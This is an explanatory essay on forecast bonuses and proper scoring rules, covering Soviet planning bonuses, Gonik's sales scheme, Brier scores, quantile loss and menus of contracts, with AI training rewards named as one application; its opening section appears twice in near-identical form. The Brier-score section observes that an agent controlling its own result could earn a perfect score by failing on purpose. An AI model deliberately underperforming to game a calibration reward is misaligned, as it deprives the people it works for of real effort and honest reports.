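# Incentive schemes that reward accurate self-forecasts of performance

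## Why people understate what they can do, and how a forecast bonus tries to stop it

A forecast bonus is a payment that depends on both a forecast (F), what someone says they will achieve, and a result (A), what they do achieve. Economists call the party that does the work and makes the forecast the agent, and the party that sets the pay rule the principal. Examples of agents and their principals are a factory manager and a planning ministry, a salesperson and an employer, an electricity company and a regulator, and an AI model and the developer that trains it. Agents usually know more than principals about what they can do, and they often have good reason not to reveal it. The principal sets a forecast bonus so that an agent expects to earn the most by forecasting honestly.

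Soviet planners introduced a scheme of this kind for industry in 1971. In 1978 Jacob Gonik described one for the sales force of IBM Brazil. The idea reached British utilities in 2004, when the energy regulator Ofgem offered network companies a menu of contracts in its *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review*. Each company chooses from a set of pay rules, designed so that its choice reveals what it expects to achieve. In the 2020s AI researchers began to train models with rewards that depend on both the model's stated chance of success and whether it succeeds.

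### The trouble with an ordinary quota

Suppose a factory manager can make 120 units this year, but her superiors do not know it. They pay her $1,000 for reaching the target and $6 for each unit above it. If she tells them the truth, they set the target at 120, she meets it, and she earns $1,000. If she says her machinery is worn out and gets a target of 100, she makes the same 120 units and earns $1,120.

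The low target also protects her against bad luck. With a target of 100, she can lose two weeks to a broken machine and still collect the $1,000, but any mishap would make her miss a target of 120. Slack is the difference between what an agent expects to achieve and the lower target the agent asks for, which here is 20 units.

Her superiors know that managers do this, so they discount what she tells them and raise the target, and she has to plead harder next time. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003), an attack on company budgeting by a Harvard Business School economist, follows one firm through this process from May to November. The heads of its business units began with forecasts that they were very likely to reach but that were "not so ridiculous as to infuriate the CEO". The forecasts added up to far less than the profit the chief executive wanted, and the two sides spent the summer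 haggling over the gap. The better negotiators took on less of it, so in the end a unit's target depended as much on its president's bargaining as on its prospects.

Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, which brought the 1971 reform to the attention of many Western economists, distinguished two problems. The first arises before the principal sets the target, when the manager understates her capacity in order to get an easy target. The second arises afterwards, when she limits her output. Planners tend to start next year's target from this year's result, so a manager who has obtained a target of 100 may stop at 103, because producing 120 would reveal her capacity. Holding back now to avoid higher targets later is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman adds that a target set too high can have a similar effect, since a manager who is going to miss it anyway may choose to miss it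 by a wide margin.

The two problems need different remedies. A forecast bonus addresses the first. Weitzman thought the Soviet version would reduce the second problem but not remove it, and he left that problem out of his formal model as "very messy".

### Why not pay by the unit?

A simple fix would be to drop the target. If the factory pays its manager $10 for every unit, whatever anyone expected of her, she gains nothing by understating how much she can produce.

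Jensen recommends something close to this. He would keep budgets for planning but take them out of pay and promotion, so that the bonus rises in a straight line with the result and 120 units earn the same amount whatever the target was. Some evidence supports him, but not much. He estimates that such a change could raise productivity by 50 to 100% in the worst-affected workplaces, but this relies on records that one researcher, Donald Roy, secretly kept while working in a machine shop for almost a year, and Jensen says he knows of no good aggregate figures. Rigoglioso (2011), reporting on research at Stanford's business school, describes a Fortune 500 company whose sales rose by $1 million a month after it removed quotas. That figure comes from a single firm and doesn't measure how well the firm could predict its sales.

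Weitzman's concern is prediction. He accepts that payment by the unit might do well enough where nobody has to plan around the output. But a tractor factory waiting for gearboxes has to know roughly how many will come. If too few arrive, the assembly line stops, and the shortage passes down to whoever was waiting for the tractors. If too many arrive, the extras sit in a shed. Weitzman argues that an unexpected surplus of such parts and materials is practically worthless, so a manager who delivers 120 units without warning does much less good than one who promised 120 and delivered them.

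This also happens inside companies. Jensen describes a regional sales head at a large beverage company who forecast far too little demand for one quarter so that he could easily beat the figure, and insisted that it was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's core product during the holiday season. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, a study of Gonik's scheme, starts from the premise that salespeople have market knowledge that the firm needs for other decisions. Sometimes the forecast matters more than the output. Weitzman gives the example of a government that hires a firm to build a pilot nuclear reactor, largely to find out what such reactors cost, and would like the firm's honest estimate before the money is spent.

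Jensen and Weitzman agree that somebody has to forecast, but they disagree about whether pay should depend on the forecast. I think neither gives a complete answer.

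## Why people understate what they can do, and how a forecast bonus tries to stop it

A forecast bonus is a payment that depends on both a forecast (F), which is what someone says they will achieve, and a result (A), which is what they do achieve. In economics, the agent does the work and makes the forecast, and the principal sets the pay rule. The agent and principal may be a factory manager and a planning ministry, a salesperson and an employer, an electricity company and a regulator, or an AI model and the developer that trains it. Agents usually know more than principals about what they can do, and they often have good reason not to reveal it. The principal sets a forecast bonus so that the agent expects to earn the most by forecasting honestly.

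Soviet planners introduced a scheme of this kind for industry in 1971. In 1978 Jacob Gonik described one for the sales force of IBM Brazil. The energy regulator Ofgem brought the idea to British utilities in 2004. Its *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* offered network companies a menu of contracts, a set of pay rules designed so that a company's choice reveals what it expects to achieve. In the 2020s AI researchers began to train models with rewards that depend on both the model's stated chance of success and whether it succeeds.

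### The trouble with an ordinary quota

Suppose a factory manager can make 120 units this year, but her superiors don't know it. They pay $1,000 for reaching the target and $6 for each unit above it. If she tells them the truth, they set the target at 120 and she earns $1,000 for meeting it. If she says her machinery is worn out and gets a target of 100, she makes the same 120 units and earns $1,120.

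The low target also protects her against bad luck. With a target of 100, she can lose two weeks to a broken machine and still collect the $1,000, but a target of 120 leaves no margin for such a loss. The gap between what an agent expects to achieve and the lower target the agent asks for is called slack, and here it is 20 units.

Her superiors know that managers do this, so they discount what she tells them and raise the target, and she pleads harder the next time. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003), an attack on company budgeting by a Harvard Business School economist, follows one firm's budget process from May to November. The heads of its business units began with forecasts they were very likely to meet but that were "not so ridiculous as to infuriate the CEO". These fell far short of the profit the chief executive wanted, and the two sides then haggled over the difference. The better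 negotiators took on much smaller shares of it, so a unit's target depended partly on how well its head bargained.

In *The new Soviet incentive model*, an early formal analysis of the 1971 reform, Weitzman (1976) distinguished two problems. Before the principal sets the target, the manager understates what she can produce so that she gets an easy one. Afterwards, she may hold back output because planners tend to base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who has won a target of 100 may stop at 103, since producing 120 would show that she could meet a higher target. Holding back in this way is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman adds that a target set too high can also do harm, since the manager may then be tempted to miss it badly.

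A forecast bonus addresses the first problem. Weitzman thought the Soviet version would make the second problem less acute but not remove it, and he left that problem out of his formal model as "very messy".

### Why not pay by the unit?

A simple solution would be to drop the target. If the factory pays its manager $10 for every unit regardless of expectations, she gains nothing by understating how much she can produce.

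Jensen recommends something close to this. He would keep budgets for planning but stop using them to set pay and decide promotions. The bonus would rise along a straight line with the result, so 120 units would earn the same amount whatever the target was. Some evidence supports him, though not much. He estimates that such a change could raise productivity by 50 to 100% in workplaces with target-based pay, but he relies on records that one researcher, Donald Roy, secretly kept while working in a machine shop for almost a year, and he knows of no good aggregate figures. Rigoglioso (2011), reporting on research at Stanford's business school, describes a Fortune 500 company whose sales rose by $1 million a month when it removed quotas. This is one firm, and the figure measures its sales, not how accurately it forecast them.

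Weitzman cares about prediction. He accepts that payment by the unit might do well enough where nobody has to plan around the output. But a tractor factory waiting for gearboxes has to know roughly how many will come. If too few arrive, the assembly line stops and whoever was waiting for the tractors goes short too, while any extra gearboxes sit in a shed. For parts and materials like these, Weitzman argues, a surplus is practically worthless, so a manager who unexpectedly delivers 120 units has done much less good than one who promised 120 and delivered them.

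The same thing happens inside companies. Jensen tells of a regional sales head at a large beverage company who forecast far too little demand for one quarter so that he could easily beat the figure, and insisted that the forecast was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's core product during the holiday season. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, a study of Gonik's scheme, starts from the premise that many other decisions in the firm require the market knowledge that salespeople hold. Sometimes the forecast is worth more than the output. Weitzman gives the example of a government that hires a firm to build a pilot nuclear reactor mainly to find out what such a reactor costs, and that would like the firm's honest estimate as early as possible.

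Jensen and Weitzman agree that somebody has to forecast, but they disagree over whether pay should depend on the forecast. Straight-line pay removes the manager's financial reason to lie, but it gives her no reason to be careful, since she earns the same whether she forecasts 100, 120 or 200. Her forecast will probably depend on some other motive, such as wanting a bigger allocation of steel or a quiet year.

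Removing the bonus does not remove every temptation to misreport. In a laboratory study by Schweitzer and colleagues, cited by Jensen, people who narrowly missed a goal lied about their result 48% of the time when the goal carried a reward and 34.8% of the time when it did not. The rate was 14.8% when the experimenters had only asked people to do their best. These lies were about results, not forecasts, but they suggest that a target can distort reporting even without a bonus. When other people badly need the forecast, there is a case for paying for it.

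### How a forecast bonus works

The Soviet scheme, as Weitzman describes it, has three steps.

1. The principal announces a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it, together with three rates that will apply later.
2. The agent states its own forecast, which may be higher or lower than the tentative target. Each unit above the tentative target adds a fixed amount to the bonus on offer, and each unit below it takes the same amount away. This amount is the forecast rate (β).
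3. When the result is in, the principal settles up. If the agent has done better than its forecast, it gets something extra for each additional unit, at the overshoot rate (α). If it has done worse, it loses something for each missing unit, at the shortfall rate (γ).

The scheme depends on the order of the three rates. A unit that the agent forecast and delivered must earn more than one delivered without a forecast, or the agent would do better to forecast too low. The deduction for a unit that was forecast but not delivered must be larger than what the agent gained by forecasting it, so that forecasting too high doesn't pay.

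Suppose the manager who can make 120 units is on such a scheme, with a tentative target of 100 units and a bonus of $1,000. The bonus rises by $10 for each unit she adds to the forecast and by $6 for each unit she makes above it, and falls by $14 for each unit she falls short. If she forecasts 120 and makes 120, she earns $1,200. If she forecasts 100 and makes 120, she earns $1,120, the same as under the old quota, so understating her forecast costs her $80. If she forecasts 140 and makes 120, the bonus on offer rises to $1,400, but she loses $280 for the 20 missing units and again earns $1,120.

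The manager can still gain by haggling over the tentative target. If she could talk it down to 80 with the same $1,000 attached, an honest forecast of 120 would earn her $1,400 instead of $1,200. Weitzman's model rules this out by assuming that the planners set the tentative target from their own best knowledge and that the manager acts as if nothing she does now will affect later targets. A principal who relies on the agent for the tentative target brings back much of the incentive to understate, now at the stage when that target is set.

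The example is also simplified in that the manager knows exactly what she can make. Real managers have a range in mind, and Weitzman derived a formula for the point they would choose in that range, given the three rates.

### Honest probabilities

Some forecasts answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether an AI model will solve a given problem. The natural forecast is then a probability, and the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

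Weather forecasters ran into the incentive problem early. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that grading systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to predict how a forecast would affect the grade than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they thought. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts. A lower score is better.

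Take an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of success, and treat the score as a penalty.

| Stated chance | Penalty if it succeeds | Penalty if it fails | Penalty it should expect, believing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two penalties by the agent's own belief. An agent who believes the chance of success is 70% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is lower than for any other statement. Overstating or understating the chance by 20 points raises the expected penalty by the same amount.

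A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the true belief is the only best answer. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is strictly proper. A penalty equal to the gap itself is not proper. Under that penalty, an agent that believes 70% would expect to lose 0.42 if it said so and 0.30 if it claimed certainty, so it would claim certainty. A rule that gives a point whenever the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens is proper but not strictly proper. The same agent would do as well by saying 51% or 99% as by saying 70%, so the principal cannot tell which it believes.

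A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging this takes many forecasts. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts for calibration. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones, but they were much too confident when they gave rain a high chance.

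A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. In another of Brier's examples it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without ever telling one day from another, and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts, which moved up and down with the weather, scored about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) give the single-probability form used here.)

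A forecast bonus rewards both a good result and an accurate forecast, while the Brier score measures only accuracy. An agent that forecasts a 0% chance of success and then fails therefore receives a perfect Brier score. This hardly matters for weather forecasters, who cannot control the weather, but an agent that controls its own result can get a perfect score by failing on purpose.

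## Theory: which forecast the bonus formula draws out

When the manager is unsure of her result, the forecast that pays best depends on the three bonus rates. Weitzman started from the simpler case in which she knows exactly how much she can produce.

### The model without uncertainty

Two formulas sum up the Soviet scheme, with T for the tentative target and B for the bonus fund attached to it. The first gives the fund after the manager has stated her forecast:

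planned fund = B + β(F − T)

The second gives the bonus once the result is in:

- if A is at least F, bonus = planned fund + α(A − F)
- if A is less than F, bonus = planned fund − γ(F − A)

All three rates must be positive, with α below β and β below γ. The Soviet standards, which Weitzman took from the newspaper *Ekonomicheskaya Gazeta*, required γ to be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. If β is 1, the closest spacing they allow is α = 0.7 and γ = 1.3. Suppose the tentative target is 100 units, the fund is 50 thousand roubles, and the manager knows she can make 120 units.

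| Forecast | Planned fund | Adjustment after she makes 120 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +14 | 64 |
| 110 | 60 | +7 | 67 |
| 120 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 130 | 80 | −13 | 67 |
| 140 | 90 | −26 | 64 |

Each unit she adds to her forecast raises her bonus by 0.3 (β − α) up to 120 and lowers it by 0.3 (γ − β) beyond that. She could forecast too low without reducing her bonus if α equaled β, or too high if γ equaled β.

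### Pay minus a penalty for error

A little algebra makes the bonus easier to understand. Replace β(F − T) with β(A − T) + β(F − A), which is the same quantity, and collect the terms:

bonus = (B − βT) + βA − error penalty

- if the result is above the forecast, error penalty = (β − α) × (A − F)
- if the result is below the forecast, error penalty = (γ − β) × (F − A)

In the example, B − βT is −50 and the penalty is 0.3 per unit in both directions. A manager who makes 120 therefore earns 70, less 0.3 for each unit by which her forecast was wrong. A forecast of 100 or 140 is wrong by 20 and costs her 6.

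*The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models* (Hildebrandt, 1976) derives these two penalties by rearranging the expression for the expected bonus. Hildebrandt, an Air Force major who taught economics at the US Air Force Academy, wanted to compare Soviet bonuses with American defence contracts.

In this form the bonus is a constant plus a payment of β per unit, minus a fine for inaccuracy. The forecast affects only the fine, and the tentative target and tentative fund affect only the constant. Haggling over the target or the fund therefore does not change the manager's best forecast, at least if she cares only about this year.

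The penalty is also fairly small. A forecast that is wrong by a sixth of output costs the manager under 9% of her bonus. The principal can increase the penalty by spreading the rates further apart, but the penalty for beating a forecast, β − α, cannot reach β unless α falls to zero. The manager would then earn nothing for output above her forecast and have no financial reason to exceed it.

### When the manager is unsure

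Now suppose she thinks that any result from 100 to 140 is equally likely. Weitzman found her best forecast by differentiating her expected bonus, but the same argument works in words. Consider what happens if she raises her forecast by one unit. If the result turns out to be above the forecast, her error is one unit smaller and she saves β − α. If the result turns out to be below it, her error is one unit larger and she loses another γ − β. Call the chance that she meets the forecast p. Raising the forecast is worthwhile as long as

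p(β − α) > (1 − p)(γ − β)

The higher she goes, the smaller p becomes, and she should stop when the two sides are equal. That happens when

p = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

At the rates 0.7, 1 and 1.3, p is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. She therefore forecasts her median, 120, which she is as likely to beat as to miss. She forecasts her median whenever β is midway between α and γ. If the planners raise γ to 2, p becomes 1/1.3, or about 77%, and she forecasts 109, which she expects to meet that often.

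| α | β | γ | Chance of meeting the best forecast | Best forecast, if 100 to 140 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 50% | 120 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 77% | 109 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 | 75% | 110 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 33% | 127 |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 25% | 130 |

Raising α or γ makes forecasts more cautious, and raising β makes them more ambitious. A higher α pays the manager more for output above her forecast, so she loses less by forecasting low.

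A manager's best forecast under the scheme can differ from her average result, and the difference can matter a great deal. Suppose she expects to make 120 units, or 60 if her main press breaks, and she puts the chance of a breakdown at 20%. Her average is 108. At the median rates her best forecast is 120, and it stays at 120 when γ is 2, because she still has an 80% chance of meeting it. If a ministry adds up honest forecasts from 100 factories like hers, it will expect 12,000 units and get about 10,800, so its plan will be about 11% too high.

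Other economists had analysed Soviet bonuses before Weitzman. Wang (1993), in *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems*, a London School of Economics thesis on Chinese state enterprises, gives a formula that Michael Ellman published in 1973 for an earlier Soviet scheme, announced in 1965. It pays for each planned unit, pays a lower rate for units above the plan, and deducts a higher rate for units that fall short. These rates are already in the right order, but the formula leaves out uncertainty, which Wang lists among the reasons offered for why Soviet firms went on choosing slack plans. L. S. Fan also wrote on the subject in a short 1975 article, *On the Reward System*. Weitzman cites Ellman and Fan and says only that the earlier studies were less explicit about the analysis. His version includes a formula for p, which Ellman's lacks.

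### Scoring a percentile

A percentile, or quantile, is a level that the result has a given chance of falling below. A forecast that the manager expects to meet 77% of the time is her 23rd percentile, and her median is her 50th.

Statisticians score forecasts of this kind with quantile loss, or pinball loss. For the 23rd percentile, the loss is 0.23 for each unit by which the result exceeds the forecast and 0.77 for each unit by which it falls short. Multiplying both by 1.3 gives 0.3 and 1, the two error penalties in the bonus when γ is 2. In general, the error penalty is the pinball loss multiplied by γ − α. A forecast bonus is therefore a per-unit payment minus a scoring rule for a percentile.

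This also explains why an agent that believed it had a 70% chance of success did best by claiming certainty when its penalty was the plain gap between forecast and outcome. That penalty weighs errors in both directions equally, so it draws out the median. When the result can only be 0 or 1 and 1 is more likely, the median is 1. The squared gap in the Brier score draws out the average instead, which for such a result is the probability of a 1.

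A principal can also make the opposite mistake. *Evaluating quantile assessments* shows that scoring rules designed for probabilities give the wrong incentives when the forecaster has to state a percentile, and that a family of linear rules gives the right ones. If a principal fined the manager in proportion to the square of her error, she would report the average result she expects, 108 in the broken-press example, even if he had asked for the figure she was 77% sure of meeting.

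*Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) distinguishes asking for the probability that a quantity falls within a given range from asking for the level that corresponds to a given probability. A planner could ask the manager how likely she is to make 110 units and score her answer as a probability, or he could ask what number she is 77% sure of making. Asking for the number is more direct if he needs a single figure for a plan. To learn how uncertain she is, he can ask for several percentiles at once and give each its own pair of penalties.

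Other rules besides pinball loss also work. Thomson (1978), in *Eliciting Production Possibilities from a Well-Informed Manager*, worked out every bonus scheme under which a manager does best by truthfully reporting a given percentile of possible output. One simple variation applies the pinball penalties to the logarithms of the forecast and the result, so that the fine depends on the percentage error. Logarithms keep the possible results in the same order, so the manager still aims at the same percentile. This would suit a ministry whose factories differ greatly in size, since an error of 20 units matters much more at a small workshop than at a large plant.

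### Choosing the rates

Weitzman thought the rates should reflect what a forecast is worth to the people who rely on it. He would set β in proportion to the value to the economy of one more unit promised in advance, α to the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ to the cost of an unexpected one-unit shortfall. The forecast that earns the manager the largest bonus is then also the best target for the economy, provided the planners treat it as the output that will actually arrive. If they quietly add 10% because they assume managers aim low, the rates no longer match how they use the forecast.

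Suppose a gearbox that the tractor factory expects is worth 100, an unannounced one is worth 10, and each missing one costs 300. The formula gives p = 200/290, or 69%. The best promise is high enough to fail almost one year in three, despite the cost of a shortage, because a gearbox that the supplier could have promised and didn't is almost wasted. If a missing gearbox costs 900 instead, the best promise is one that the supplier keeps 90% of the time. Weitzman expected the cost of a shortage to be high for raw materials and basic parts.

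Hildebrandt noticed that this is a standard problem in managing stock. A baker who bakes too many loaves throws some away, and one who bakes too few turns customers away, so the best number balances the two expected losses. Here the forecast corresponds to the number of loaves baked, and the result to the number customers want. An unsold loaf costs γ − β, and a lost sale costs β − α.

Hildebrandt also saw a use for the idea in American military and space contracts. The government has to prepare for new equipment, for example by training maintenance staff, before it knows how well the equipment will perform. Its later costs therefore depend on both the performance the contractor forecasts and the performance it delivers. Hildebrandt proposed that the contractor bear a fixed share of those costs. If the costs rise and fall in straight lines with the forecast and the error, the contract is the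 Soviet bonus. He wrote in 1976 that American contracts did not yet put any incentive on the target itself.

If a manager calculates exactly and cares only about her bonus, her forecast depends only on the ratios of the gaps between the rates. Rates of 7, 10 and 13 give the same forecast as 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and in Hildebrandt's account the overall scale determines how the planners and the enterprise divide the gains. For any other manager the scale probably does affect the forecast, because the incentive is very weak close to the best forecast. If the manager who expects between 100 and 140 says 115 instead of 120, her expected bonus falls from 67 to about 66.8, a loss of 0.3%. A mild dislike of missing targets could easily outweigh that loss.

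An honest manager also has reason to dislike the median rates, because under them she misses her forecast half the time. A principal who treats each miss as a failure will get lower forecasts than the formula predicts. If he wants forecasts that managers usually meet, he should set the bonus rates to elicit them and expect output to exceed the forecast in most years.

Weitzman knew of no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates. The published standards fixed only minimum gaps between them, so the percentile could vary from one enterprise to another. A ministry comparing two forecasts would need to know each enterprise's rates to tell which manager was more optimistic.

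### Managers who dislike risk

The formula for p assumes that the manager cares only about her average bonus, which Weitzman thought reasonable when the uncertainty is small. Most people are risk averse, meaning that losing 1,000 roubles hurts them more than gaining 1,000 pleases them. The manager's bonus is always lower when she misses her forecast than when she meets it, so each rouble matters more to her in the years when she pays the shortfall penalty. She therefore lowers her forecast, and Weitzman could then conclude only that the chance of meeting it is at least (γ − β)/(γ − α).

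How much higher it is depends on the person. Suppose the manager's only income is her bonus and she cares equally about each percentage change in it, a common textbook assumption (logarithmic utility). At the median rates, with results from 100 to 140 equally likely, her best forecast falls from 120 to about 117, and she meets it 57% or 58% of the time. If she also has a salary of 100, with the same beliefs and rates, her best forecast is about 119, because a bad year cuts her income by a smaller percentage. A ministry that receives a forecast of 117 cannot tell whether the manager is cautious about money or expects a worse year.

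In principle the planners could correct for this by lowering γ. The right correction depends on R, the ratio of what a rouble is worth to her, on average, in the years when she misses to what it is worth in the years when she meets the forecast. Her chance of meeting it then satisfies

p / (1 − p) = R × (γ − β) / (β − α)

If she is indifferent to risk, R is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. For the manager without a salary, R is about 1.35. The planners would have to guess R for each manager. R also changes with the rates, so correcting the rates using last year's R would change R again and leave the correction slightly wrong.

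Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model: Comment*, extended the one-year model to a firm that dislikes risk. Ekern (1979), in a second comment under the same title, found that the way the firm's forecast responds to changes in the planners' figures depends crucially on its absolute risk aversion, which measures how strongly it dislikes a gamble of a fixed size at each level of income. The tentative fund, for example, has no effect on the forecast of a manager who is indifferent to risk. For a manager who cares about percentage changes in income, adding 100 to the fund has the same effect as a salary of 100, so a larger fund leads to a higher forecast from the same factory.

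Laboratory experimenters can avoid the problem by paying in tickets for a lottery with one fixed prize, so that a better score gives a better chance of winning. Someone who wants the prize should then aim for the highest average number of tickets, however much she dislikes risking money. It would probably be hard to offer a factory manager her annual bonus on those terms.

### Forecasts that affect more than the bonus

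The model also assumes that a forecast affects only pay. But planners want forecasts to help them make decisions, and some of those decisions affect the forecaster. Wang reviews work from the late 1970s by Loeb and Magat and by Conn on what happens when planners use managers' reports to allocate capital.

Suppose the ministry gives more machines to factories with higher forecasts. A manager who can make 120 units with her present equipment earns a bonus of 70 if she forecasts 120. If she forecasts 130, she gets extra machines and makes 127. Her planned fund is 80, and she loses 3.9 for the three missing units, which leaves her with 76.1. This exaggeration raises her bonus if the machines add more than about 2.3 units to her output. The machines might have added ten units in another factory, but her bonus doesn't depend on that.

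The error penalty can still stop her if the machines are of little use. But where an extra machine raises output noticeably, the gain from getting it can easily exceed the penalty for a forecast that was slightly too high. If other managers report honestly, each manager can gain by exaggerating. Conn concluded that a scheme which pays each manager only for her own output cannot give the best incentives when planners also use her forecast to allocate resources. This problem does not arise in Weitzman's model because it holds each factory's inputs fixed, though Soviet planners wanted the forecasts largely to help them share out steel and machinery.

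## Theory: when the forecaster also controls the result

So far, the manager's output has depended only on luck, so she could forecast it but not change it. Real managers can also work harder or stop the machines early. A principal can use this control to get more output, but the manager can use it to make a bad forecast come true.

### Working to meet the forecast

Weitzman added effort to his model in a simple way. Suppose the manager finds late in the year that she will miss her forecast, and can close the gap by working overtime. Each extra unit is as unpleasant to her as losing an amount e from her bonus. If e is γ or more, she would rather accept the deduction, and nothing changes. If e is less than γ, she works until she reaches the forecast. A missing unit then costs her e instead of γ, so e takes the place of γ in the formula:

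p = (e − β) / (e − α)

Here p is the chance that she would have met the forecast without overtime. In an example with rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, results before overtime are equally likely to fall anywhere from 100 to 140, and overtime costs 1.1 per unit. The formula then gives p = 0.1/0.4, or 25%, so she forecasts 130 instead of 120. She works overtime to reach 130 in three years out of four. Her output never falls below 130, and her average output rises from 120 to about 131.

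The size of the rates now matters, as well as their ratios. If the planners cut all three by 40%, to 0.42, 0.6 and 0.78, overtime costs her more than the deduction, so she stops working overtime and forecasts 120 again. Weitzman concluded that when effort matters, the rates should equal the full value of a promised unit, a surprise unit and a missing unit, not just be proportional to those values.

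Overtime usually gets harder the more of it one does. Wang reviews a 1978 model by Miller and Thornton that allows for this. The manager states her forecast, sees how lucky the year is, and then decides how hard to work. In a bad year she works until one more unit would cost her γ, and still falls short of the forecast. In a good year she works until one more unit would cost her α, and exceeds it. In the years between she hits it exactly. She sets the forecast so that the cost of her last unit of effort, averaged over possible good and bad years, equals β.

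Suppose that she would make between 100 and 120 units without extra effort, and that the tenth extra unit costs her 1, the thirteenth 1.3 and so on. At the same rates, she forecasts 120. She adds 13 units in the worst year and makes 113, adds 7 in the best year and makes 127, and makes exactly 120 in 30% of years. If the ministry simply paid her 1 per unit, she would add 10 units every year and make between 110 and 130. Her average in this example is 120 under both schemes, but the forecast bonus makes her work harder in bad years and less hard in good ones, which keeps her output closer to her forecast.

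Miller and Thornton concluded that the scheme still encourages the manager to report accurately what she expects to achieve, but what she expects now depends on how hard she plans to work. A manager who could make 140 with some effort has therefore forecast honestly if she promises 100 and makes 100.

### Is the bonus a good contract?

Weitzman studied how a manager responds to a given scheme. A principal also wants to know which scheme to choose when he can't see her effort or the state of her factory. A fixed bonus for meeting a fixed target is risky for him. In a 1972 model by Keren, which Wang also reviews, raising the target increases effort until the bonus no longer justifies the extra work, and then output drops back to its minimum. To set the target just below that point, the planner would have to know both what the factory can produce and how much its manager dislikes work.

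Holmstrom (1982) studied the choice of incentive scheme in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model*, first circulated in 1979. According to *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983), he showed that a scheme that lets the firm revise its target generally does better than one with a fixed target. That is plausible, because a revisable target lets the planner use what the firm knows. The result assumes that the planner commits to the scheme in advance. Freixas and colleagues object that planners usually do not, and that a firm will behave differently if it expects the terms to change.

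The forecast bonus does better than a fixed target, but it is not necessarily the best possible contract. It applies the same α, β and γ to every forecast, so a manager who forecasts 200 units has the same incentive to make one more as a manager who forecasts 50. A principal may want that incentive to vary with the forecast, which a menu of contracts allows.

### Menus of contracts

The simplest menu has two contracts, each with a fixed sum and a payment per unit, which economists call the agent's share. Suppose a factory can make either 80 or 120 units, and only its manager knows which. She could earn $900 elsewhere.

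| Contract | Fixed sum | Share per unit | Pay if she makes 80 | Pay if she makes 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | $580 | $4 | $900 | $1,060 |
| High forecast | −$100 | $10 | $700 | $1,100 |

The manager of the weak factory chooses the low-forecast contract and the manager of the strong one chooses the high-forecast contract, so the principal learns from the manager's choice which factory he has.

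The menu works because the share is larger in the contract meant for the larger output. This has to be so in any menu that separates managers. Call the two expected outputs L and H, with H the larger, and write each contract as a fixed sum plus a share. The first manager must prefer her own contract at output L, and the second must prefer hers at output H. Adding those two conditions cancels the fixed sums and leaves

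(high share − low share) × (H − L) ≥ 0

so the high share cannot be the smaller one. If a principal reversed the shares, the strong manager would want whichever contract had the larger share, and the weak manager would want the other.

The menu pays the strong manager $1,100, although she would have worked for $900. The principal could cut the fixed sum in her contract by $40, but if her pay fell below $1,060, she would earn more by posing as a weak manager. He must therefore pay her at least $160 above the $900. This extra pay equals the low contract's share of $4 per unit times the 40 units by which she outproduces the weak factory.

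Reducing the low contract's share would reduce the extra pay. With a share of zero and a fixed sum of $900, a strong manager would gain nothing by posing as a weak one, but the manager of a weak factory would have no financial reason to work. Freixas and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a planner, assuming that each rouble paid to a firm costs society more than a rouble, for example because the taxes that fund it do damage. In their best menu, the productive firm earns the full value of its last unit of output, after allowing for that cost, and keeps a surplus. The other firm has a weaker incentive, produces less than it otherwise should, and keeps no surplus. When unproductive firms are more common, their lost output matters more, so with straight-line contracts the planner sets a higher share for them and the productive firm keeps more. The planner could avoid paying the surplus by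 offering only a contract that the unproductive firm would refuse, but would then lose that firm's output.

When effort is hidden too, each contract must also induce the right amount of work. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* models a salesperson who faces either a good or a bad market. In each market, the salesperson must choose the intended contract, prefer it to leaving the firm, and find the planned effort worthwhile, so the firm's menu of contracts has to satisfy six conditions at once. In the paper's numerical tests, such a menu earned the firm more than Gonik's bonus, apparently because Gonik's scheme could not induce different amounts of effort in different markets.

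### Menus as scoring rules

The principal can offer more than two contracts. Suppose he offers one for every possible forecast F, with a share of F/10 per unit and a fixed deduction of F²/20. A manager who expects to make 120 units compares these contracts.

| Forecast | Fixed sum | Share per unit | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −320 | 8 | 640 |
| 100 | −500 | 10 | 700 |
| 120 | −720 | 12 | 720 |
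| 140 | −980 | 14 | 700 |

The honest forecast pays best, and the loss from any other is the square of the misstatement divided by 20. Rearranging the contract shows why:

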